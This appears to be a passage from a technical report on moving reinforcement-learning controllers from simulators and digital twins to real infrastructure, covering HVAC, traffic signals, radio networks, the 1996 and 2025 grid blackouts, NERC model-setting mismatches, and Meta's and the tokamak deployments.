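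The simulator also did not model lost commands or occupants changing the temperature setting. In the real building, the valve relays sat in a metal cabinet that weakened the Wi-Fi signal, and a relay that missed a command might not get another for half an hour. Occupants who felt no immediate change after adjusting the temperature adjusted it again.

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes a more demanding comparison that Silvestri and colleagues ran in simulation. Their agent controlled a building that stores heat in its own structure, and they trained it on a simplified thermal model fitted to measurements. They compared it with an idealised *predictive controller*, which plans ahead with a model at every step. The agent kept temperatures just as steady but used 29% more energy. They then moved it to the real building. Temperature records alone would not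 have shown the difference in energy use, so a field trial needs to measure both temperature and energy.

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which a predictive controller and an RL agent each ran for a month in an occupied house in a cold climate. That is a long trial for this field. But two controllers can't heat the same building at the same time, so any difference in their results may be partly due to the weather or the occupants.

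### Traffic signals

Traffic research has many sim-to-real experiments, but very few of them were run on real streets. For instance, *Sim2Real Transfer for Traffic Signal Control* (Da, Mei et al., 2023) reported a significant improvement "in the real world" based on an evaluation in a simulated traffic environment.

In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) train agents in one simulator and test them in a second, which they acknowledge is a substitute for a real street. They first adjust the simulated vehicles until a policy produces nearly the same travel times in both simulators. Then they introduce one difference at a time, such as a broken sensor, a delayed signal change or slower driving in snow. Any loss of performance after that must come from the difference they introduced, whereas on a real street all the causes would act at once.

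They tried 33 such settings on ten road networks modelled on places in the United States, Germany and China. Every type of difference worsened the agents' performance, and delay worsened it the most. Many real signals count down before they change, so a green light selected by an agent may start 20 to 60 seconds later, when the queues have moved. Performance tended to drop most on congested networks.

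The design is limited because the second simulator contains only the differences that someone thought to include. It has no pedestrians, for example. Most of the published values also come from a single run.

Building a simulation from real data doesn't show how an agent will perform on real equipment. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) uses hourly vehicle counts and the true road layout from a junction in Kuwait, but leaves several parameters at the simulator's defaults. Hourly counts determine how many cars arrive, but not how quickly they pull away when the light turns green. The study had no measured queues or delays to compare with the simulated ones.

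Two kinds of test bench come closer to real road conditions. Zhang, Zachar and colleagues (2026) connected commercial signal controllers to a simulation so that an algorithm can command them in real time, with an internal delay of under a millisecond. Because the controllers are real but the cars are simulated, the bench can reveal a command that the hardware rejects but cannot correct a wrong model of how people drive. Duckietown's *Reproducible Sim-to-Real Traffic Signal Control Environment* describes a bench that makes the opposite compromise and uses physical miniature cars. Researchers ran three signal policies repeatedly on it and found acceptably small variation in throughput, waiting time and battery use. Measuring the gap between simulation and reality requires this repeatability, because otherwise the variation between runs could be larger than the gap.

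### Radio networks and particle accelerators

Unlike traffic researchers, radio researchers can use real equipment and simulate only the air between radios. Colosseum, a large test facility at Northeastern University in the United States, connects software-controlled radios by cable to a bank of programmable chips that distort each signal as distance, buildings and interference would. Its counterpart, Arena, has 24 radios that transmit through 64 antennas in an indoor laboratory, as *Colosseum* (2024) describes.

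*Colosseum as a Digital Twin* (2023) compared the same small cellular network, with one base station and three user devices, in Colosseum and over the air. Stationary devices received about 5 megabits per second in both, but the rate was less steady over the air. The experiment involved no learned policy, for which the unsteadiness could matter more than the matching averages. The agent in *Percentile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning and Reward Based Personalization* (2025) receives a new network state every 250 milliseconds and allocates radio capacity accordingly, so it reacts to brief dips that an average hides. Its tests took place in Colosseum, over cable.

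*PandORA* (2024) trained 23 controllers on data from 89 hours of emulated operation, then tested them in emulation for more than 38 hours. It also tested them at a location that was not in the training data, which is a sensible check, but that location was emulated too.

Pure simulators leave out more, including retransmissions after errors, the capacity that control messages use, and processing delays (*MORPH*, 2026). *MORPH* also explains that training on the physical test networks instead is difficult because learning there is slow and unstable, and the agent can observe only part of what is happening. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds that a working network reports its state late and in aggregated form, while the number of users keeps changing.

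Work on particle accelerators is further along. Anzalone calls accelerator control the most mature use of RL in high-energy physics, with policies running on real machines. Operators already measure the objective, such as the share of the beam that gets through, so a policy's score on the real machine is comparatively easy to obtain. The survey still lists sim-to-real transfer and the lack of shared benchmarks among the field's open problems. A policy running on a real accelerator proves that transfer is possible, but to measure the gap between simulated and real performance, researchers would also have to publish the same policy's simulated score on the same task.

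Access to real equipment is another difficulty. Zhou and colleagues cite the controller that DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained in simulation and then ran on a fusion reactor. The controller handled complex tasks there, but only institutions with access to that reactor can extend or check the work.

### What the remedies recovered

The share of a gap that a remedy closes is the reduction in the gap divided by its original size. Calculating it requires at least two scores from real equipment, one with the remedy and one without, and most field trials publish only the score with the remedy. The best comparative evidence therefore comes from Al Rafi and colleagues, who used a second simulator as a stand-in for the real world. They tested 18 methods and allowed each at most 100 episodes in that simulator.

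**System identification** is another name for calibration. In a simple case, Manjavacas and colleagues changed the humidity and sunlight in their twin. They report that the agent performed better afterwards but give no figure for the improvement. The real data came from sensors already in the house, but someone had to notice the mismatch and work out that showers were responsible.

*Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts radio conditions from a map of building heights. The researcher calibrated it with 10% of the measurement data, then ran the calibrated version, an uncalibrated version, a ray-tracing model and the measured conditions ten times each in Colosseum. Comparing the signal strengths properly validates the channel model, but it doesn't test whether a policy trained on the calibrated version would do better over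 the air.

**Domain randomisation** needs no real data if engineers choose the ranges themselves. Al Rafi and colleagues compared it with system identification on changed traffic dynamics, such as slower driving in rain. It recovered about as much of the lost performance as system identification, which used 100 episodes from the stand-in street. Randomisation did best of all where the real signals forbid certain phase changes, provided that a filter, which needs only the signal's rulebook, also blocked illegal requests.

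**Grounded action transformation** corrects the simulator's behaviour without changing its parameters. It works as follows:

1. Run a policy on the real system and fit a model that predicts the next real state from the current state and action.
2. Fit a second model, on simulator data, that finds the action which would take the simulator from one given state to another.
3. During training, let the policy choose an action. Use the first model to predict where the real system would go, and the second to find a substitute action that takes the simulator there.
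4. Execute the substitute, but let the policy learn as if the simulator had executed its own choice.

If a policy chooses a green light that would clear ten cars in the simulator but only six on a wet road, the simulator instead carries out an action that clears about six. The policy therefore learns from roughly the result its choice would have on the wet road.

The method fails if the first model is wrong, because the simulator then imitates traffic behaviour that doesn't match the real street. *Uncertainty-aware Grounded Action Transformation towards Sim-to-Real Transfer for Traffic Signal Control* (2023) adds an estimate of the model's uncertainty and rejects substitute actions when that uncertainty is too high. This check appears to matter a great deal. In Al Rafi and colleagues' tests on changed dynamics, the plain method recovered almost nothing, while the version with the check recovered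 about as much as randomisation. Both versions used 100 episodes from the simulation that stood in for the real world. If each episode were a weekday rush hour at a real junction, collecting them would take 20 weeks.

The gap caused by delay was the largest and shrank the most. The successful methods predicted traffic conditions at the time a command would take effect and chose an action for those conditions. Training with the delay but without prediction helped far less. The predictors still worked when they assumed a 20-second countdown and the actual countdown lasted up to 60 seconds.

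Elsewhere the results were inconsistent. When sensors failed, even the best remedy sometimes led to longer travel times than no remedy. The same method could help on one road network and do harm on another. On the least congested network, there was little to gain, and results got worse in several settings. Engineers therefore can't assume that adding a remedy as a precaution will do no harm.

**Adaptation on real data** lets the policy keep learning after the transfer. The strongest recent figures come from laboratory robots. In *TwinBridge*, Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2026) taught a robot five tasks, including loading a centrifuge and using a pipette. After at most 25 minutes of real practice per task, during which a person could step in, the robot succeeded without help in 98% of its final attempts. Without a simulation-trained policy to start from, it succeeded in 92%.

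These percentages come from ten attempts per task, so they compare 49 successes out of 50 with 46, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The choice of reward made a much bigger difference. In the twin, software can detect exactly when the robot has gripped a tube or lined it up. The team used this information, with a small set of labelled real images, to train a model that scores progress from camera pictures. Without a simulation-trained policy, learning with these detailed rewards gave 46 successes out of 50. A comparable method whose only feedback was whether the whole task had succeeded gave 22. These results suggest that the twin helped more by providing data for the reward model than by training the policy in simulation.

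Twenty-five minutes is very little real data, and a robot can collect it with little risk because it can drop a tube and try again. Collecting even that much on a grid would be riskier, because an agent would learn the most from attempts that break voltage limits.

### Whether simulation ranks policies correctly

An inaccurate simulator might still be useful for choosing between policies. If it scores every policy 20 points too high, the best policy still ranks first.

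Researchers check this with correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1. *Pearson's r* measures how closely the real scores follow a straight line when plotted against the simulated ones. *Spearman's ρ* does the same with the policies' ranks instead of their scores. *Kendall's τ* is the number of pairs of policies that simulation puts in the right order minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs.

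None of the infrastructure experiments above includes a correlation between simulated and real scores. Al Rafi and colleagues report r = 0.79, but that compares the simulator results of two types of learning agent, each with its best remedy. It shows that the networks and settings that were hard for one type were usually hard for the other.

In 2020, Abhishek Kadian and colleagues tested robot navigation policies in a simulated building and on a real robot, and found a correlation of only 0.18 between the two sets of success rates. The policies had learned to slide along walls, which the simulator allowed but the real robot could not do. After the team changed the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844. One exploitable flaw can therefore make a simulator rank policies badly, and fixing it can greatly improve the ranking.

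A high rank correlation may not be enough for an operator, who will install only the top policy. Suppose a twin ranks 20 policies correctly except that it puts the worst one first. Of the 190 pairs, 171 are in the right order and 19 in the wrong one, so τ is 0.8 and ρ is 0.71. Both values are high, yet an operator who relies on the ranking will install the worst policy. Optimisation bias makes it likely that the top-ranked policy is overrated. A ranking test should therefore include several of the highest-scoring policies and report how they performed on the real system, along with the correlation over the whole list.

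### Rare and system-wide failures

Nearly all of these trials were small. Al Rafi and colleagues' largest network has 16 signals, *PandORA*'s has one base station and six users, and the Madrid trial covered one house. These systems have too few parts for a failure to spread from one part to another.

The Madrid agent could cause a problem that appears only when many homes use it. The time of day is among the inputs that most influence its decisions, so if 100,000 homes ran copies of it, many might turn up their heat pumps in the same half-hour. If each drew an extra 2 kilowatts, the grid would have to supply up to 200 megawatts more at short notice. Each house would still be comfortable, so single-house trials would pass. Even ten years of trials in one house would not reveal the problem, because it comes from many homes increasing their demand at once.

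Researchers also reasonably choose trials in which failure does no harm, but this excludes the cases that worry operators most. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an agent that switches several circuit breakers in quick succession without allowing for their real delays, and so causes a short circuit, a fire or a system-wide shutdown. They built their rig around a video game to rule out such damage. A laboratory can measure the delay of one breaker, but engineers have mostly had to use records of past grid failures to learn how thousands of relays, generators and controllers respond to each other during a collapse.

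## Grid disturbances: what recorded failures show about infrastructure models

When a grid fails, instruments across the network record voltages, frequencies and power flows. Engineers can give a simulator the same starting conditions and faults, and compare its output with the recordings.

Recorded grid failures are a biased sample. Planners prevent many of the failures that their models predict, so the ones that still happen are disproportionately those that the models missed. The records are therefore good evidence of how models go wrong, but not of how often they do.

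The cases below involve planning models, not live twins. Engineers use planning models to study possible faults and to decide how much power the lines may safely carry. But a twin that simulates the seconds after a fault needs the same data about the same generators, controls and relays, and the planning files are the obvious source.

### The outage of 10 August 1996

On the afternoon of Saturday, August 10, 1996, large amounts of power were flowing south from Canada and the upper Columbia River to California. Two 500-kilovolt (kV) lines in the Pacific Northwest were already out of service, and transformer maintenance had weakened voltage control. *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) describes what happened next.

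At 15:42:37 a line carrying 1,300 megawatts (MW) sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Its power shifted to other lines, some of which were soon carrying 115% of their rated load. About five minutes later, a faulty relay tripped one of those lines, and another sagged into a tree. At 15:47:37 the 13 generators of the McNary hydroelectric plant began to trip one after another because their protection malfunctioned. Power and voltage across the region started to swing about once every four seconds.

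Automatic controls raised the output of other plants to replace McNary's. Most of the replacement power came from the upper Columbia, which put more load on already strained lines, and voltages fell further. At 15:48:52, 75 seconds after the first McNary trip, the lines to California disconnected. The western grid broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost a total of 30,390 MW.

Swings like these are normal on a large grid and usually die away. Engineers use a *damping ratio* to describe how quickly they do so. If the ratio is positive, each swing is smaller than the one before. If it is zero, the swings stay the same size, and if it is negative, they grow. On 10 August the ratio started near zero and fell to −7.62% just before the break-up, which means each swing was by then about 60% larger than the last.

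Kosterev and colleagues at the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency in the region, replayed the event in simulation. They took the starting conditions from control-room measurements made shortly before the collapse. They modelled the equipment's behaviour using the standard database for the western grid, which contained data supplied by individual utilities.

In the simulation, the swings died away. Voltages did not fall, and the frequency dipped only 60% as far as it had in reality. The simulated direct-current line to California carried steady power, whereas power on the real line had fluctuated and made the swings worse. Anyone relying on this model would have concluded that the grid could survive the loss of McNary.

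The starting state was right, as it would be in a well-synchronised twin, but the equipment data were wrong.

The team then made five changes:

1. **The direct-current line.** The database represented it as a link between two terminals with simple controls. The real line has four terminals, and its converters could no longer hold the power steady once the voltage at the northern end dropped too low. The team put in a detailed model that included this behaviour.
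2. **Automatic generation control.** This system adjusts power plants over tens of seconds to restore frequency and planned exchanges between regions. Engineers usually leave it out of simulations of this kind because it is slow. In 1996 the swings lasted long enough for it to matter, so the team added it at three large dams.
3. **Steam turbines.** The database assumed that large steam plants would raise their output as soon as the frequency fell. Depending on how a plant is run, its boiler may take minutes to respond. The team switched off this response, and the simulated frequency dip then closely matched the recorded one.
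4. **Voltage control on the lower Columbia.** The team added the controls that slowly adjust the voltage support from several dams, and the limiters that protect the McNary generators from overheating. They also represented two gas plants that kept reactive power in proportion to output instead of supporting the voltage, and a plant where an operator had reduced voltage support by hand.
5. **Customer demand.** After the other four changes, the simulated swings still died away too readily. The database treated demand in the Northwest and Canada as drawing a constant current. On a hot Saturday much of it came from air conditioners and irrigation pumps, so the team substituted a mixture of electric motors and other loads.

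The revised model reproduced the growing swings closely:

| Stage | Recorded frequency and damping | Simulated after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Swings begin | 0.266 Hz, 0% | 0.247 Hz, 0% |
| After other plants raised output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

This match is impressive, but the team had used the same record to decide what to change, so it is calibration rather than validation under the definitions given earlier.

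The changes to the direct-current line and the three dams are easier to trust than the change to customer demand. Engineers could confirm, without looking at the recorded swings, that the line has four terminals and that the dams were on automatic control that afternoon. Motors were a sensible guess for demand on a hot day, but Kosterev and colleagues changed the loads because the simulation was still too stable, and they could see from the recordings how much less stable it needed to be.

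A model can fit a recording well because two of its errors cancel. Suppose, for simplicity, that the damping ratio is the sum of one contribution from customer demand and another from everything else. One model might have −3.0 from demand and +0.4 from the rest, and another −1.0 and −1.6. Both give −2.6, so both fit the afternoon of 10 August, and the 1996 recordings alone can't show which is right. On a cool day, when the motors are off and demand contributes nothing, the first model gives +0.4 and the swings die away, while the second gives −1.6 and they grow.

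The team also supplied the model with the order of events, so the model did not have to predict that the McNary generators would trip. The comparison ends when the lines to California opened, before the rest of the collapse. A proper validation would run the revised model, without further changes, on a different disturbance.

Utilities nonetheless adopted the changes on an interim basis to calculate how much power the lines could carry. This was reasonable because a partly tested correction was safer than a model known to make the grid look stable when it wasn't.

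### Settings in the field and in the model

Many of the errors in the 1996 model concerned large machines, whose response to a fault depends partly on physics. Solar farms, batteries and many wind farms connect to the grid through inverters, which are electronic converters run by software. How these *inverter-based* plants respond to a fault depends heavily on their settings, and someone can change a setting in a few minutes.

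The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's high-voltage grids, examined ten large disturbances since 2016 in which such plants unexpectedly cut their output (NERC, 2025). The cuts totaled nearly 15,000 MW, including about 10,000 MW between 2020 and 2024. NERC lists poor models and studies among the contributing causes.

It had asked plant owners in June 2024 for their settings and models. So few replied that it extended the deadline by two months. Many owners did not have the information readily available, and several large ones had trouble finding even basic controller settings without help from manufacturers or consultants.

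For 150 plants, NERC compared the settings that owners reported from the field with the values in two kinds of model file: the one that the owner had submitted, and the *interconnection-wide* model, which combines thousands of components into a simulation of a whole synchronised grid. It looked at these settings:

- **Frequency response** is a switch that determines whether the plant adjusts its output when the grid frequency departs from 60 hertz (Hz).
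- **Down-droop gain** determines how much the plant cuts its output when the frequency is too high. With a gain of 20, a frequency 0.1 Hz beyond the point where the plant starts to respond would cut output by 20 × 0.1/60, or 3.3% of capacity.
- **Up-droop gain** is the equivalent for raising output when the frequency is too low.
- **The low-frequency and high-frequency deadbands** are the departures from 60 Hz that the plant ignores. With a low-frequency deadband of 0.036 Hz, for example, it would do nothing until the frequency fell below 59.964 Hz.
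- **The ride-through thresholds** are the low and high voltages at which the plant stops normal operation and enters *ride-through*, a mode intended to keep it connected during a disturbance. Entering it changes the current that the plant feeds into the grid.

The table gives the share of comparisons in which the values matched.

| Setting | Field and owner's file | Owner's file and interconnection-wide model | Field and interconnection-wide model |
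|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | 87% | 84% | 87% |
| Down-droop gain | 40% | 45% | 30% |
| Up-droop gain | 41% | 70% | 46% |
| Low-frequency deadband | 42% | 68% | 35% |
| High-frequency deadband | 40% | 70% | 33% |
| Low-voltage ride-through threshold | 38% | 69% | 27% |
| High-voltage ride-through threshold | 52% | 66% | 37% |

The models usually predict correctly whether a plant responds to frequency, but they usually get the details of that response wrong. Much of the disagreement arises before the plant's owner submits a model file. More arises when someone assembles the interconnection-wide model from files that may be out of date.

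Comparing one model document with another would have missed most of the mismatches between models and field settings. Owners also typed their model's ride-through thresholds into NERC's form by hand, and these entries matched their model files in 93% of cases for low voltage and 95% for high voltage. The same files matched the reported field settings in only 38% of cases for low voltage and 52% for high voltage.

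The percentages rely on field values that owners reported and NERC did not check against the devices, so some mismatches may be reporting errors. They also count mismatches without measuring their size. A threshold that is wrong by 0.01 may make no difference to a study, while a larger error could determine whether a whole region's solar plants keep running.

About two-thirds of the protection settings were stricter than the equipment required, so those plants would disconnect before their hardware was in danger. This suggests that models may tend to overstate how much disturbance plants can withstand without disconnecting, if modellers who don't know the settings use the manufacturer's stated capability instead.

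In May 2025 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. According to NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry* (2025), the planning process had not predicted the major events, and NERC's own studies could not reproduce them afterwards. This is worse than in 1996, when engineers could at least get their models to agree with the records after the fact. The alert urges owners to confirm that the installed plant matches the one studied, and to check after every firmware update that the control settings have not returned to factory values. Owners and planners had to report their progress by August 2025, but the actions are not mandatory standards, so there is no penalty for leaving them undone.

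### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Shortly after half past twelve on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, who published their final report in March 2026. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2026), a set of slides on the findings, describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first of its kind, because excessive voltage caused it.

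The voltage on a grid depends on *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage was. When their output fell, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose.

*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), since updated with the panel's findings, calculates how much reactive power absorption the grid lost. In the 48 seconds from 12:32:00, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. At a typical ratio of reactive to active power of 0.2, that removed about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) of absorption. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped because of overvoltage, disconnecting plants that had been producing 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAr. The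 voltage rose again, and more plants tripped near Badajoz 19 seconds later and in several other provinces a second or two after that. By 12:33:19 the peninsula was losing synchronism with the rest of Europe.

Just before the Granada trip, the voltage on the local 400 kV network was 417.9 kV, or 1.045 times its nominal value. That was below the usual European limit of 420 kV and well below Spain's limit of 435 kV. It was also below the Zhangjiagang project's limit of 1.07 times nominal, so an agent with that limit would have counted the voltage as a success.

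The relay was measuring a different voltage from the grid's. Overvoltage relays often sit on the plant's side of a transformer, where the voltage depends on the transformer's ratio. If that ratio were 0.97, for instance, a voltage of 1.045 on the grid would be about 1.077 at the relay. The transformer can adjust its ratio, but each adjustment typically takes 30 to 120 seconds to begin. Albustami and Taha point out that the standard programs for checking a grid's security in real time calculate settled voltages on the transmission network and don't consider these relays.

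Some relays also had the wrong settings. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel found some plants had trip thresholds below the required voltage, and that some tripped without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Other controls were too slow. Bialek (2026) notes that operators in Spain switch shunt reactors, the large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

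The panel simulated how the day might have gone differently. According to Power Magazine's summary, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more inertia (spinning mass, which slows changes in frequency) would not have kept the peninsula synchronised with the rest of Europe. Both results are counterfactual, so their credibility depends on how well the same model reproduces what actually happened. The panel could not get all the data it needed to check this.

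*The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* (Rouco, 2026) presents a separate simulation by researchers at Comillas university in Madrid. They reconstructed the state of the grid at 12:30 and disconnected renewable plants in the south-west one after another. The simulated voltage rose as it had on the day. At Carmona, near Seville, the model reached the point of collapse after the loss of 1,268 MW. The three trips in Rouco's account total 1,635 MW, so the result is consistent with the blackout.

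Rouco then repeated the calculation for the plants running two days later, when five gas-fired units were on in Andalusia. The margin rose to 2,758 MW, which would have been enough to absorb the trips. That conclusion depends on how much generation was lost. Rouco counts 550 MW for the third group of trips, but ENTSO-E's slides give 928 MW, which raises the total to 2,010 MW. Power Magazine puts the total loss over 78 seconds at more than 2,500 MW. If all of that counted against the margin, less than 260 MW would have remained.

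Two Spanish power companies, Endesa and Iberdrola, commissioned the study and provided its data. Rouco attributes the blackout to a shortage of conventional plants able to control voltage. The panel, however, found no single cause and noted that some conventional plants that were running had not given the required voltage support. The simulation may be right despite the companies' interest, but outsiders can't easily check it because, according to Rouco, the team could not have done the work with public information.

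Albustami and Taha took a third approach and reproduced the mechanism on a 2,000-node test network with renewable plants protected by relays. Their method estimates how close each relay is to tripping, and it flagged every event that set off further trips in a more detailed simulation of the same network. This is good evidence that a model with relays can produce a cascade of this kind, but it doesn't show that any existing model of the Spanish grid would have predicted the cascade there.

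WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's caveats about missing and unreliable data. The panel could not determine why some plants tripped before the blackout because their owners had no fault recordings. Many events happened so close together that inaccurate clocks left their order uncertain. The grid operator could not observe parts of the network, so the panel had to estimate how much generation had disconnected there, and it warned that its list might omit some trips.

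Small solar installations were especially hard to track. Power Magazine reports that demand on the local networks appeared to rise by about 317 MW in the last minute, partly because rooftop panels were switching off. Another 208 MW of small wind and solar plants cut their output or disconnected for unknown reasons.

The gaps affect any later test of a model on this event. In 1996, Kosterev and colleagues could give their simulation a known sequence of faults. Anyone replaying the Iberian blackout must estimate part of the sequence, and because those estimates can be adjusted, a good fit is easier to get and less informative. The panel recommended that operators save a common model of the European grid immediately after any future major event.

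EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) found no public account of which decision-support tools the Spanish operator's control room had or how they performed. Endesa and Iberdrola also sponsored this review, which drew on the panel's earlier factual report. Such tools typically run every five or ten minutes, so a rapid series of manual switching actions can leave their latest results out of date. Operators made more than a hundred of these actions that morning.

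### Why live data leaves many of these errors in place

The same kinds of error recur across three decades: controls missing from the model, wrong settings, poorly represented demand, and unrecorded changes. A digital twin's steady supply of measurements helps with some of these errors far more than with others.

Ordinary operating data help least with protection settings. A relay that trips at 1.06 times nominal voltage and one that trips at 1.10 behave identically at 1.03, so years of such data may not distinguish them. Similarly, if a twin omits a control that acts only in emergencies, its predictions will be right until an emergency occurs.

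Live data gives engineers more information about demand, but a substation meter shows only how much power a district draws. It does not show what share goes to motors, which react to a voltage drop differently from heaters or lamps, or how much demand rooftop solar is offsetting behind the meter. Small natural disturbances, such as a nearby line switching, reveal something about this mix, but an estimate made on a January night may be wrong for an August afternoon.

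Unrecorded changes cause *drift*, the growing disagreement between a twin and its plant. Drift can be gradual, as when equipment wears, or sudden, as when a firmware update restores factory settings. A twin can become wrong within hours of passing validation, with no visible sign until the next fault. In 1996, an operator's manual adjustment at one plant made the standard data wrong.

The most direct remedy is to read the settings from the devices regularly and after every update, and compare them with the twin. Operators can also learn from small failures. The Iberian panel recommended routinely investigating every unexpected generator trip in normal operation. Each trip is a smaller version of the tests described here, and trips are much more common than blackouts.

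### What an agent would learn from a wrong ride-through setting

Suppose an agent controls voltage in a region with five solar plants, all absorbing reactive power. As in the Zhangjiagang project, it is rewarded for cutting line losses and penalised if any voltage exceeds 1.07 times nominal. The twin assumes the plants stay connected up to 1.10, but the real plants all disconnect at 1.06. Human operators have always kept the voltage near 1.03, so the plants have never tripped and nothing in the records contradicts the twin.

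The agent soon learns that raising the voltage increases its reward. Delivering the same power at a higher voltage takes less current, and line losses depend on the square of the current, so raising the voltage from 1.03 to 1.055 cuts losses by about 4.7%. Suppose ordinary fluctuations raise the voltage by at most another 0.01. In the twin, the voltage then peaks at 1.065, which exceeds no limit and trips nothing, so the agent receives its full reward in every test.

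On the real grid, the first fluctuation to 1.065 disconnects all five plants. If each plant's absorption was holding the voltage down by 0.01, the voltage jumps to 1.115, and other plants with correct settings of 1.10 disconnect as well. The agent has no experience with this because no plant ever tripped in training. The disconnections may also be over before the agent can act. The Zhangjiagang agent acted every five minutes, while in Spain only about 21 seconds passed between the Granada trip and the last of the three groups of disconnections.

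A power-flow check of the agent's commands would not help, because it would approve the settled voltage of 1.055.

The damage depends on how many plants share the error. If only one of the five had the wrong setting, its trip would raise the voltage to 1.075, which is above the limit, but the other four would stay connected and the agent could lower the voltage at its next step. Shared errors are quite plausible because five manufacturers account for 83% of the inverter-based capacity in NERC's data, and one faulty update could reset a large part of a manufacturer's fleet.

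An error in the opposite direction would do little harm. If the twin's plants tripped at 1.06 and the real ones at 1.10, the agent would keep the voltage lower than necessary and miss some of the savings. But because of optimisation bias, training leads the agent to exploit a setting that is too generous and avoid one that is too strict.

The example is simplified, because NERC's figures are for the voltage at which a plant enters ride-through mode, and a plant in that mode may stay connected and only change its current. The voltage would then jump by less, but the agent would still have learned to operate in a range where the twin's predictions are wrong.

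Domain randomisation would change what the agent learns. Suppose each practice round drew one threshold for all five plants, anywhere between 1.04 and 1.12 with equal probability. A policy that lets the voltage reach 1.065 would trip the plants in about 31% of rounds, while one that holds it at 1.03, with peaks of 1.04, would never trip them. With a large enough penalty for trips, the agent would stay near 1.03, as the human operators did, and give up the 4.7% saving. The operator could recover part of that saving by sending someone to check the relay settings.

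## Industrial deployments of AI trained in simulated plants

A few teams have moved a trained agent from a simulator to a working plant and published the results. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes an agent that sets the airflow in a group of data centres. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes agents trained to control a fusion experiment.

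Two other teams instead trained cooling agents on the plant's own records. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes work at two sites with the equipment company Trane. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes work in a commercial data centre in China. These two cases help in judging how much a simulator contributes to a success in cooling.

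| Deployment | Trained on | What the agent set | Result on the plant | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Physics simulator, started from past records | Airflow | 20% less fan energy, 4% less water | The building system's original airflow setting |
| Degrave and colleagues | Physics simulator | Voltages of 19 magnetic coils, 10,000 times a second | Typical errors of 0.62 kiloamperes (kA) in current and 0.75 cm in shape | Goals of 5 kA and 2 cm |
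| Luo and colleagues | Plant records | 12 settings of a chiller plant, every five minutes | 9% and 13% less energy | A tuned rule-based controller on alternate days |
| Zhan and colleagues | Plant records | Fans and water valves of up to 11 cooling units, every five minutes | 14–21% less cooling-unit energy for the same server energy | The existing controllers on other days |

### Airflow in Meta's data centres

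Meta's data centres take in outside air, condition it and blow it through the server halls. Too much air wastes fan power and water, and too little lets hot exhaust flow back to the servers. Meta's simulator calculates temperatures, air pressures and energy use from the building's geometry, materials, equipment and control logic. Meta says it runs on past records and invented scenarios, so under Liu and David's strict typology it is a digital model rather than a digital twin.

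During training, the agent tries various airflows from each recorded starting point. The simulator predicts the outcomes, and the best-scoring choices become the training data for the policy. This selection is open to optimisation bias, because if the simulator wrongly predicts that a low airflow is enough, that airflow scores well and stays in the training data.

Meta (2022) tested the simulator on a severe winter storm in Texas. Engineers gave it the conditions at midnight on 7 February 2021, and then only the outside air conditions, the server load and the setpoints for temperature and airflow. Over 15 days, its predictions of the temperature of the air entering the hall were off by an average of 0.5°F (0.3°C). On 24 random dates in 2021, the average error was 1.3°F (0.7°C).

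Meta did not fit the model to sensor data from the storm, so this is validation rather than calibration. The test is weaker than it looks because the engineers supplied the temperature setpoint, and the plant's controls are designed to keep the air close to it. Predicting that the air would always be at the setpoint might have scored well too, but Meta does not report that comparison. The test also covered air on its way into the hall, while the agent's limits apply to temperature and pressure inside it. The old control system chose the airflow during the storm, so the test provides little evidence about the model's accuracy at the lower airflows the agent later chose.

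Meta's agent has set the airflow directly in one pilot region since 2021. Meta reports that temperatures never left the permitted range. It describes no fallback, manual override or failure. The pilot probably had a fallback, but outsiders can't tell what it was or how often it was needed.

The 20% saving applies to the supply fans, not the whole site. Fan power rises with roughly the cube of fan speed, so the agent needed to cut airflow by only about 7%. Meta's published plot compares the agent's settings with the original system's over the same week. If the savings come from that comparison, they may be too high, because the original system calculates its airflow partly from the hall's temperature and pressure, which the agent has already changed. In a hall that the agent keeps slightly warmer, the original system would set a higher airflow than if it had been controlling the hall throughout.

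### Plasma in a tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that it conducts electricity. The Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV) is a research machine at the Swiss Plasma Center. Stretching the plasma vertically helps it keep its heat but makes it unstable. In the hardest of Degrave and colleagues' stability tests, a small vertical displacement left uncorrected would have nearly tripled every 0.7 milliseconds, or about every seven control steps.

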